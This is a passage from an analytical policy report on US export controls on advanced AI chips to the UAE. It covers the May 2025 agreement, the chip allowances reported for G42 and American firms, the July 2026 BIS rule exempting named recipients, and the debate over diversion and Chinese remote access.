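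The two governments also released slightly different versions of the campus announcement. In the American version, Sheikh Tahnoon praised "today's agreement". In the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, he praised "today's unveiling of this campus", and the embassy changed Lutnick's quotation in the same way. The UAE may have wanted to keep a commercial project separate from an agreement between governments, but neither side explained the change.

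### The duty to invest in the United States

Under the agreement, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Read literally, this commitment would require the UAE to match a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi by funding another five gigawatts in the United States. The White House gave no deadline and did not explain whether the UAE's earlier investments would count.

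Journalists described the duty in two other ways. Two people familiar with a draft told Reuters that G42 itself would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE (Malay Mail, 2025). In October, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* said each side would match the other's contributions dollar for dollar. These two requirements could differ greatly in practice, because the same sum buys less computing power where land, labour or electricity costs more.

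The White House presented the agreement as support for the UAE's earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The pledge averages about $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual GDP, which Fortune (2025) put at roughly $540 billion.

The UAE also wanted easier access for its investments. The Business Council said the US Treasury was reforming CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, and creating a special track for preferred investors. The council expected these changes to help Abu Dhabi state funds such as Mubadala.

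### The promises on security

The White House said the UAE had promised to "further align" its national security regulations with US regulations, including strong protections against the diversion of American technology. In September 2024 the two governments had said only that they intended to align their rules on AI. But in 2025 they still did not publish a list of Emirati laws to change or a date for changing them.

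Commerce added that the two countries would strengthen "know your customer" checks to control who could use the campus's computing power. Two days before the signing, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that Bloomberg's sources could not say whether the administration would stop UAE data centres from training AI models for Chinese companies.

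The UAE's ambassador to the United States gave the fullest public description two weeks later. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) wrote that Emirati organisations approved to buy the chips would work within a "Regulated Technology Environment". They would follow rules on physical security and cybersecurity, undergo regular audits and outside checks, and accept "active oversight by both nations' governments". Under the 2024 contract between Microsoft and G42, only Microsoft could penalise a breach. Government oversight would be a stronger safeguard, but Al Otaiba did not publish the rules or say what would happen to a company that broke them.

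The two governments also stressed different owners for the chips. Lutnick said "American companies will operate the data centers" and sell American-managed cloud services from them. Al Otaiba wrote about Emirati organisations acquiring the technology themselves. The reported terms allowed both, but US officials spent much of the following summer debating whether to sell directly to G42.

### The reported allowance

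On 13 May, Hawkins and colleagues reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. The 500,000 figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters while the governments were still negotiating.

Reuters reported the same annual number and division two days later. Its sources said the arrangement would run from 2025 through at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. They named Microsoft and Oracle as possible participants. They warned the terms could change, and one said opposition within the US government had grown over the previous day.

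Most of the other figures reported that week measured different things. Bloomberg's headline figure of more than a million chips was the total for the full period. At 500,000 a year, the total would be 1.5 million by the end of 2027, or 3 million by the end of 2030. Bloomberg also reported that G42 could buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older chip, which would take a smaller number of newer chips to provide.

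Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND estimated that the finished five-gigawatt campus could power up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National (2025) reported. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The estimate describes the campus's capacity, not the number of chips the United States had agreed to sell. Al Otaiba expected only 200 megawatts to be ready in 2026, enough for about 100,000 B200s. If Emirati and American companies had imported a million chips by the end of that year, they would have had to install most of them elsewhere or keep them in storage.

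The draft also did not define an "advanced" chip. One of Reuters' sources said a working group would settle the definition later, along with the security requirements. The definition could change the value of the allowance severalfold, because Nvidia was about to replace its Blackwell chips, which include the B200, with a more powerful generation called Rubin.

### How the allowance compares with the cancelled quota

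To compare the reported allowance with the diffusion rule's default quota, which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, one has to choose a chip. The B200 was among Nvidia's most advanced in May 2025 and has a TPP of about 36,000, against 15,800 for an H100. On that basis, a year's allowance comes to

$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 36{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 1.14 \text{ million H100s}$$

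The table gives running totals in H100 equivalents, calculated on the assumption that buyers used the full allowance every year and that all the chips were B200s. The default quota is spread evenly over three years, although BIS set only a total. The last column gives the diffusion rule's limit for an Emirati company that BIS had approved as a validated end user.

| By the end of | Reported allowance | Default country quota | G42's fifth of the allowance | Limit for one validated company |
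|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.14 million | 17,000 | 228,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026 | 2.28 million | 33,000 | 456,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 3.42 million | 50,000 | 684,000 | 320,000 |

By the end of 2027, the whole allowance would be 68 times the default quota. It would be 30 times the quota if all the chips were H100s, and about 114 times if they were the more powerful GB300s that Commerce later approved for G42. Each Nvidia GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100.

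These ratios exaggerate the change because the quota did not cover chips for validated companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its guidance. If G42 had been validated, the fairer comparison would be with the company limit in the last column. By 2027, G42's share of the allowance would be about twice that limit if the chips were B200s, and 3.6 times if they were GB300s. Bloomberg's sources put G42's share at about four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed, and Reuters reported a tripling or quadrupling. Those figures were probably based on the company limit and on chips more powerful than the B200. But G42 never obtained validated status, and without it the company would have had to share the country's 50,000 H100s with other buyers.

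The change was also large for American companies. Their four-fifths of the allowance would come to 1.2 million B200s over three years, equivalent to 2.7 million H100s. Under the diffusion rule's 7% limit, they would together have needed about 39 million H100s worldwide to install that many in the UAE.

### The case each government made

US officials described the agreement as a way to spread American technology before China could offer an alternative. Lutnick said extending "the world's leading American tech stack" to a strategic partner would advance Trump's aim of "U.S. AI dominance". A tech stack is the set of products an AI service runs on, from chips to cloud software. The Biden administration had also sought US dominance in AI but had limited how much computing power went abroad.

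David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, spent several days in the UAE before the president's trip and was central to the talks. He argued that China was catching up fast, that the United States was "no longer the only game in town", and that the country that built its network of partners fastest would win. In Riyadh that week, he said export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners". This seems inconsistent with the 2023 rule, in which BIS deliberately added third countries because chips might pass through them to China. Sacks may have meant that controls on China should not have grown to cover partners.

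Trump said the agreement would generate "billions and billions of dollars in business" and help the UAE become a major player in AI.

Emirati officials presented their country as a partner the United States needed. At a Business Council event on 20 May, Al Otaiba said the UAE expected the United States to win the AI race but believed it could not win without close partners. In his statement later that month, he argued that the UAE had already shown it could protect sensitive technology, since it operated some of the most sophisticated American weapons and worked with the United States on civilian nuclear energy under strict safeguards.

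Sheikh Tahnoon spoke more about the UAE's own development, saying the project would strengthen the country as a centre for advanced research. The UAE wanted an Emirati company to own some of the chips and sell services abroad, so renting time on American-owned chips would not have been enough.

The two sides' arguments were compatible as long as the UAE kept its distance from Chinese AI companies. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that the agreement let the UAE work more closely with the United States on technology while preserving its trade with China. A year later Al Otaiba went further, saying the UAE was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

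### What the agreement did in law

The agreement changed what the two governments expected to do, but it did not change the EAR. Trump did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and Congress passed no law to carry it out. BIS did not publish a rule in 2025 lifting the licence requirement for the UAE. Nvidia would still have broken the law if it had shipped H100s to G42 without a licence the day after the signing.

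The agreement did not decide licence applications in advance. Although the Commerce Secretary had signed it, the other departments that review applications could still object to each one. Trump could have settled such a dispute himself, but only if a department had appealed it all the way to him.

Under the published text, the UAE had no way to force a decision if the United States was slow to approve the chips. The text contained no dispute procedure and no minimum number of licences. The signed document may have gone further, but neither G42 nor Nvidia could enforce a reported allowance of 500,000 chips against BIS.

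The agreement made approvals more likely because refusing a licence would now mean going back on a commitment the president had announced. It also gave companies enough confidence to plan data centres before they had licences for the chips. In November 2026, Soliman still cited the agreement as a foundation for Nvidia's business in the region, telling Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, that Nvidia's deals with G42 and the Saudi company Humain "sit on government-to-government agreements".

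The US could also use the remaining licence requirement to make the UAE keep its commitments. The Commerce Department reportedly approved exports only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

In May 2025, Trump announced a path for the UAE to buy chips, but BIS had not yet licensed any under the agreement. Some later accounts treated the agreement as a licence. In February 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked for an investigation into Trump's "decision to approve the export of 500,000 advanced AI chips" in May 2025.

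### From the agreement to the first delivery

By July 2025, Commerce had still not approved any chips for the UAE under the agreement. According to Middle East Eye, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were holding up the sales because they feared China could gain access to the technology. They were also weighing new terms for the deal and considering whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon. Officials were still arguing about the security requirements because the negotiators had left them for later.

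The delay continued into the autumn. On 8 October, Al-Monitor's *Why the Nvidia-UAE chip deal has stalled* (2025) attributed it to regulatory and logistical obstacles. A day later, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had recently granted the first approvals. The licenses covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for projects in the UAE, but only for American customers such as Oracle.

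G42, which was still waiting, told Semafor in *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) that it could house and own the chips safely. Its data centres used only Western hardware and kept the computers physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, which attackers might use to get in. It did not allow Chinese nationals to work there, and it monitored computing use for signs that a customer was training a dangerously large model. Semafor added that these measures had helped G42 get licences for Nvidia chips under Biden, and that the company had few improvements left to offer. That suggests disagreement in Washington about whether to trust G42 with its own chips was a bigger obstacle in 2025 than any missing safeguard.

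It was also unclear what Trump would allow. Fortune reported on 3 November that he had said of the most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". Sixteen days later, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were among Nvidia's most advanced chips.

The US Commerce Department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor them. The department was still discussing those requirements with the companies. Al Otaiba welcomed the decision as a sign of confidence between the two governments in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025).

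The authorisation covered 35,000 chips, about a third of the 100,000 that G42 had reportedly expected each year. But at a TPP of 60,000 each, those chips have the computing power of about 133,000 H100s, more than the diffusion rule would have let a validated company hold at the end of 2025. That figure would double if Commerce was counting GB300 modules, which each contain two processors.

In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a shared monitoring system that would assure American officials that nobody was misusing its clusters. After a working group of the two governments met on 26 March, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint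 Meeting* (2026). The department also said that G42's Regulated Technology Environment was already operating, and reaffirmed the UAE's access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

On 8 May 2026, almost a year after the agreement, Al Otaiba announced at an event in Washington that a "first batch of advanced chips" had arrived and that more would follow. He did not say how many chips it contained. According to Just Security, G42 had received only that batch before BIS changed the rules for the UAE in July.

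## Approval of named recipients in the July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, two months after the UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery under the agreement, BIS began letting UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies import AI chips into the UAE without a licence. Suppliers to anyone else in the country still need one. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS expects both to become "U.S. companies" by then but did not define the term.

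### What BIS changed

BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which lifted the limits those listings had placed on licence exceptions. It did not remove any items from the control list. BIS explained in the Federal Register that items under missile, chemical or biological controls still need authorisation, but exporters have more licence exceptions to choose from.

BIS also moved the UAE into A:5, the group of favoured partners. Squire Patton Boggs found this odd, because the UAE belongs to none of the four international arrangements through which supplier countries coordinate export controls. Exporters to A:5 countries can typically use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military, space and industrial goods. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains that, for exports to the UAE,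 they can use STA only if BIS has approved the recipient by name.

Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would normally have freed exporters from the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement except for exports to recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Baker McKenzie points out that, for the most powerful chips, BIS set this out in its introduction to the rule and did not amend the regulation. BIS apparently still expects exporters to get licences for unlisted Emirati buyers after repealing the diffusion rule in November.

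| Approved recipients | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

BIS said STA would let the American companies bring in equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras for security. G42 and Core42 cannot use STA, a restriction that Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists among the rule's pitfalls. Listed recipients can receive AI chips "without a license or license exception", according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), so the exporter does not have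 to meet STA's conditions.

BIS set no limit on how many chips a listed recipient can import. Eight months earlier, the Commerce Department had authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The July list contains no such requirements. BIS also left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so their approval is not tied to a particular data centre.

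Just Security concluded that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that the department had imposed on earlier shipments. But Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the decision would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 may well keep up the audits and shared monitoring it has promised American officials, but BIS did not make them a condition of approval in the rule.

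### How another company gets on the list

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, which exporters normally use to find out how the rules apply to them. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, whether to approve the company for chips, for STA or for both. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if it is approved, to start adding it to the list. The exemption covers only listed recipients, so an approved company presumably can't benefit from it until BIS publishes the change to the list.

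On paper, the new procedure is much quicker than the 90 days allowed for a licence. It gives no formal role to the Defense and Energy departments, which can object to licence applications, although the national security adviser could pass on their views.

BIS said it would judge STA applicants case by case on US national security and foreign policy interests, including their ability to comply with the rules and their record of doing so. It published no separate criteria for chips. By contrast, a data centre applying for validated status in 2024 could read in advance what it had to show about its customers, staff and suppliers.

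American companies outside the eight have to apply too. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list.

### Which shipments still need a licence

An AI chip can go to the UAE without a licence only if the "ultimate consignee" and all "end users" are on the list. The EAR define the ultimate consignee as the main party abroad that receives the goods, and an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses them. The freight company that carries the chips does not have to be listed.

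If an unlisted Emirati bank orders a rack of GB300s, its supplier still needs a licence, as it did before July. For other goods, some of the exceptions that became available when the UAE left the D groups do not depend on the list. Squire Patton Boggs's statement that an unlisted company "gains nothing" from the UAE's new status is therefore right for AI chips but slightly overstated for other goods.

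If Core42 orders the same rack for its own use, the supplier needs no licence until 6 April 2027. But Core42 could not sell the rack to the bank without a licence, because the requirement also covers transfers between companies within the UAE. G42's other subsidiaries may also need licences, because BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries but for G42 named only G42 Cloud Technology and Core42.

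A supplier also needs a licence to export chips to a corporation owned by the UAE government, such as the telecoms company e&. BIS approved government agencies but excluded state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes, in discussing STA, that these can qualify only if BIS lists them separately. A ministry can therefore import chips for its own data centre without a licence, but an unlisted contractor needs one to import chips for its own work on a ministry project.

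BIS did not spell out in the rule what happens when a listed company serves customers who are not on the list. If the bank rents computing time over a network from Microsoft's data centre, Microsoft receives the chips and runs them, so it is probably the only end user and its supplier needs no licence. The phrase "all end users" might include cloud customers, but then a listed cloud company could serve only other listed recipients, which would make its approval almost useless. If Microsoft instead handed the machines over to the bank, the bank would be an end user and the transfer would need a licence.

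A listed recipient may also need a licence if its customer is Chinese. Being on the list does not override Part 744 of the EAR, which since November has included the control on data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The control's threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to 200 GB300s. According to Morrison Foerster, the total covers all of an operator's linked data centres, and the control can apply when an operator changes the use of chips it already has. Microsoft could therefore import chips for Emirati customers without a licence but still need one before giving a large Chinese customer access to them.

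Some news reports left out these limits. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* reported that Washington had granted UAE AI companies "free access" to chips from companies such as Nvidia. Only two Emirati companies have that access, and theirs is temporary. Freifeld (2026), in Reuters' *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, more accurately reported that the UAE government and "approved companies" could get the chips without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise described access as limited to approved entities.

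The list of named recipients probably covers most of the chips that the US and UAE governments intended for the UAE. Under the terms reported in May 2025, all the chips were to go to G42 and American companies. Suppliers still need a licence to supply a start-up in Dubai, but not to supply G42, Microsoft or Oracle, which are likely to buy far more.

### The condition that G42 become a US company

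BIS approved G42 and Core42 for 270 days. It wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to use the same application procedure as anyone else to stay on the list.

Squire Patton Boggs points out that BIS did not define the term. It could mean a company incorporated in the United States, one with its headquarters there or one that Americans own. G42 could meet the first test by registering a new parent company in Delaware, which would leave its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, in charge. Majority American ownership would be a much larger concession. Emirati officials have reportedly promised the US side that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. BIS described the eight approved American companies as "U.S.-headquartered".

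The regulation also differs from BIS's explanation, because the list does not require G42 to become an American company. A note to the list provides only that the approval will expire on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS could therefore extend the approval even if G42 stayed Emirati, or let it expire even if G42 reorganised itself as an American company.

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new US company. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said G42 had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that G42 was also exploring ways to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, according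 to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. G42 might combine the two plans by selling new shares to Americans, but raising billions would not necessarily give them a majority.

G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala. BIS evidently did not think the American stakes were enough to make it a US company. TNW argues that American ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. This overstates the protection, since BIS can remove American companies from the list too. But the eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date, which would be valuable to a company planning a five-gigawatt campus over several years.

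G42 would not lose all access to chips if it missed the deadline. It could ask to stay on the list, and its suppliers could go back to applying for licences. The rule does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received.

### The promise to MGX

BIS did not put MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped found, on the list, but it said it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX's suppliers still need licences, and other departments can still object to them. The word "involving" is broad and might cover a data centre that MGX finances for someone else.

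The promise is in BIS's introduction to the rule, not in the regulation itself, so it gave exporters no right to a licence. BIS did not explain why it singled out MGX, which had used a digital currency from a Trump-family business to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

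### The reasons BIS gave

BIS began its case by writing that the United States and the UAE had worked together for decades against Iran and its allies, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It wrote that the UAE had most recently "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS did not say what that role was. It also cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and the 2024 agreement on defence trade.

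BIS cited two economic reasons, the UAE's importance as a trade hub and its investment in the United States, which the bureau valued at more than $1 trillion. It did not explain whether that figure included any of the $1.4 trillion the UAE had pledged in 2025 but not yet spent.

BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, including goods that only pass through the country. The agency did not discuss G42's past links with China or explain why the company no longer needed a licence for each purchase. Just Security found that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return for the change.

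Most of these reasons are about the UAE's value as an ally and would apply to satellites or drones as much as to Nvidia's chips. For the chips, BIS relied mainly on the May 2025 agreement. BIS said licence-free access was consistent with that agreement and would not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States, but gave no figures to support the second claim.

### How easily the United States could withdraw the approval

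BIS added the companies to the list and the UAE to A:5 by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress or public comment, and it could remove them the same way. The rule gives the UAE no minimum period of access. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule four months after the Biden administration issued it, and a later president could also abandon the UAE's approval. According to Just Security, the decision may be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington or to shifting relationships in the Gulf.

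The approval for G42 and Core42 will expire in April 2027 unless US officials extend it, which gives them a chance to ask for more before then. BIS would have to act to end the approval for the government agencies or the American companies.

In its November rule on remote access, BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls. It said it might respond by downgrading their export status, imposing new licence requirements on chips or restricting imports from them. BIS did not single out the UAE, but it could cite the warning if Chinese companies used Emirati data centres to get around the rule.

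Withdrawing approval would be harder politically than legally. Cancelling the whole list would disrupt the plans of eight large American companies and penalise a government that BIS had just praised for helping in a war. Withdrawal would stop only future deliveries. Listed buyers could keep running the chips they had, though they would need newer ones to keep up with competitors elsewhere.

Congress could also change the terms. In November 2026 lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, and Republicans wanted to add restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement they needed, accepted a plan to attach three of the bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of them, the AI Overwatch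 Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, but would not in itself end the UAE's exemptions. The Chip Security Act could affect Emirati buyers more directly. A version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require advanced chips exported to any foreign country to have a security mechanism for checking whether they had been diverted, starting within a year of the bill becoming law. G42 could still import chips without a licence, but they would need this mechanism.

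## Whether chips in the UAE help or harm US security

When BIS approved the named recipients in July 2026, it said little about how licence-free chips in the UAE would affect US security. People who wanted to limit sales had warned that the chips could end up serving China and that the United States would lose control over powerful computing. Those who wanted to expand sales argued that refusing the UAE would help Huawei and that Emirati money and electricity would add to American computing power.

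### The case for limits

Supporters of limits point out that Chinese companies want more advanced chips than they can legally buy, so smugglers can profit from any that a foreign buyer fails to guard. In his CSIS paper on the diffusion rule, Harithas wrote that "every new deployment introduces an additional vector for diversion". He described the quotas as a way to reduce the number of surplus chips worldwide, since officials could not police every data centre.

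Supporters of limits also worry about remote access, since a Chinese developer could train a model on a rented cluster abroad and copy the finished weights back to China.

Other objections concern the location. If American companies depended on a very large cluster in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could threaten to withhold electricity or permits, or the companies might lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf. Just Security argued that the July 2026 change would increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy and encourage companies to build critical infrastructure within range of Iranian drones and missiles. Chips are also scarce, so sending them to the Gulf may leave fewer for data centres in the United States.

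### The case for supply

Supporters of selling chips to the UAE argue that a buyer refused by the United States will go to Huawei. They argue that Huawei will then have more money to improve its chips, and the buyer's engineers will get used to its software. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, thought the United States was no longer the only possible supplier.

A buyer of American chips, by contrast, stays under American rules. It needs a licence to pass them to most other companies, and it depends on American firms for software updates and the next generation of chips. If it rents computing power from an American cloud company, that company can cut off its access.

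Supporters also think diversion is manageable, because the newest chips come in large racks that are hard to smuggle and easy to count. They expect the Gulf to add computing capacity that the United States would struggle to build alone, since the region has cheap energy, plenty of capital and a record of finishing large projects quickly.

### Whether chips have leaked through the UAE

Smuggling to China is well documented elsewhere. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors said 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement disrupted attempts to send ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme.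 The Justice Department said the defendants had diverted "massive quantities" of servers to customers in China.

Far more restricted chips may have reached China than the court cases account for. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is only one firm's estimate, but it would be about 1.5 times the capacity of the planned Stargate UAE cluster.

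There is no comparable public case involving the UAE. The closest is a January 2025 Reuters report in which one unnamed person said organised smuggling had been tracked from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The allegation about G42 and Huawei concerns technology other than AI chips. Middle East Eye, citing the Financial Times, reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. If true, that is a serious reason to distrust G42.

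The UAE's apparently clean record is weak evidence that it would guard hundreds of thousands of chips well, because it had few chips to steal until 2026. The only total on record for the Biden years is Microsoft's, equivalent to about 6,800 H100s, in data centres run by an American company. G42 received its first chips under the 2025 agreement in about May 2026, so its record with those chips covers only a few months.

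### Whether Chinese companies have used chips there remotely

The best-documented example of remote use involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the company provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including in Malaysia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

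Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records and found about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Nvidia Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028. The total combines contracts with deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it probably overstates how much computing Megaspeed's customers bought. Even so, the agreements were large enough that they could matter to a leading Chinese AI developer.

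Renting chips in this way was not clearly illegal, because BIS had long treated computing over a network as outside its rules. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS made several claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster called these claims "contestable".

No similar contract for a data centre in the UAE has become public. But remote use leaves no customs record, and the Megaspeed deals became known through leaked or otherwise private company records. The lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring about remote use than about smuggling.

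In July, Just Security warned that approving named recipients would remove the existing limits on Chinese remote access in the UAE, because BIS had imposed them through licences that the recipients no longer needed. The November rule partly answers this, because a data centre in the UAE now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. If those H100s ran continuously at 40% of their rated speed, the time they would need to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for an advanced model, would be

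$$\frac{10^{26}}{760 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or more than ten years. A Chinese company could still train smaller models below the limit, or run finished ones. It could also rent from several unconnected operators, though it would struggle to combine distant clusters for a single large training run.

### The comparison with South-East Asia

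On 26 November 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to halt deliveries of servers containing its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

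BIS had just imposed a licence requirement on those four countries and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The UAE was on neither BIS's list nor Nvidia's. That might be because it was considered safer, but BIS had praised the country as a wartime partner four months earlier and would have been reluctant to embarrass it.

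| | UAE | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Licences BIS enforced before November 2026 | All buyers from 2023; named recipients exempt from July 2026 | Only buyers owned in China or another arms-embargo country |
| Public evidence of smuggling | One unnamed source | A US prosecution over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand |
| Public evidence of large-scale Chinese remote use | None | Megaspeed's agreements with Alibaba's unit |
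| Licences since November 2026 | All buyers except named recipients | All buyers except American-owned companies |

The comparison suggests that licensing helped, because the known cases are in countries where a company without Chinese owners could buy chips without a licence. Demand also differed. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reported that some Malaysian data-centre projects depended on Chinese demand, while the US Commerce Department said the Abu Dhabi campus would serve large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

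Supporters of limits can fairly reply that the UAE built its record under a licence requirement that no longer applies to its largest buyers. Unlike the old arrangement in Malaysia, though, the July list exempts only a few large, well-known recipients, so a company like Megaspeed would need a licence to import chips into the UAE. The larger risk there is that G42, or a customer of one of the American companies, provides access that US officials don't notice.

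### What an inspection can detect

Counting racks is a good check against diversion. Nvidia's leading systems hold 72 chips per rack, so the 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 would fill about 486 racks. A small team could count those in a day. The reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year would add about 6,900 racks. Counting them would take more work but would still be practical if they are in a few buildings. Inspectors could also look for Chinese equipment and check who has access to the buildings.

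But inspectors need to know that the racks match their labels. FDD (2026) reported that smugglers had used false serial numbers and other deceptions ahead of customs inspections of warehouses. Inspectors in Abu Dhabi would have a stronger check if they queried the running chips for their IDs and compared these with Nvidia's sales records. Regular checks would matter too, since inspectors who visit once a year learn little about the other months.

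To identify remote users, officials need the operator's customer records and usage logs, because counting racks doesn't show who is using the chips. They also need to know who owns each customer. The Alibaba unit in the Megaspeed records is called Apex Enterprise Solutions, and an inspector could not identify its parent from that name. In the November rule, BIS requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, but officials still depend on the operator to do this well and report honestly.

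Inspectors would also find it hard to detect the theft of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Just Security expected weights in the Gulf to become harder to protect after July because US officials had less visibility and legal authority there. G42's promised monitoring system might help with both problems if it shows American officials who is using the chips and how.

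### How many chips Huawei could export

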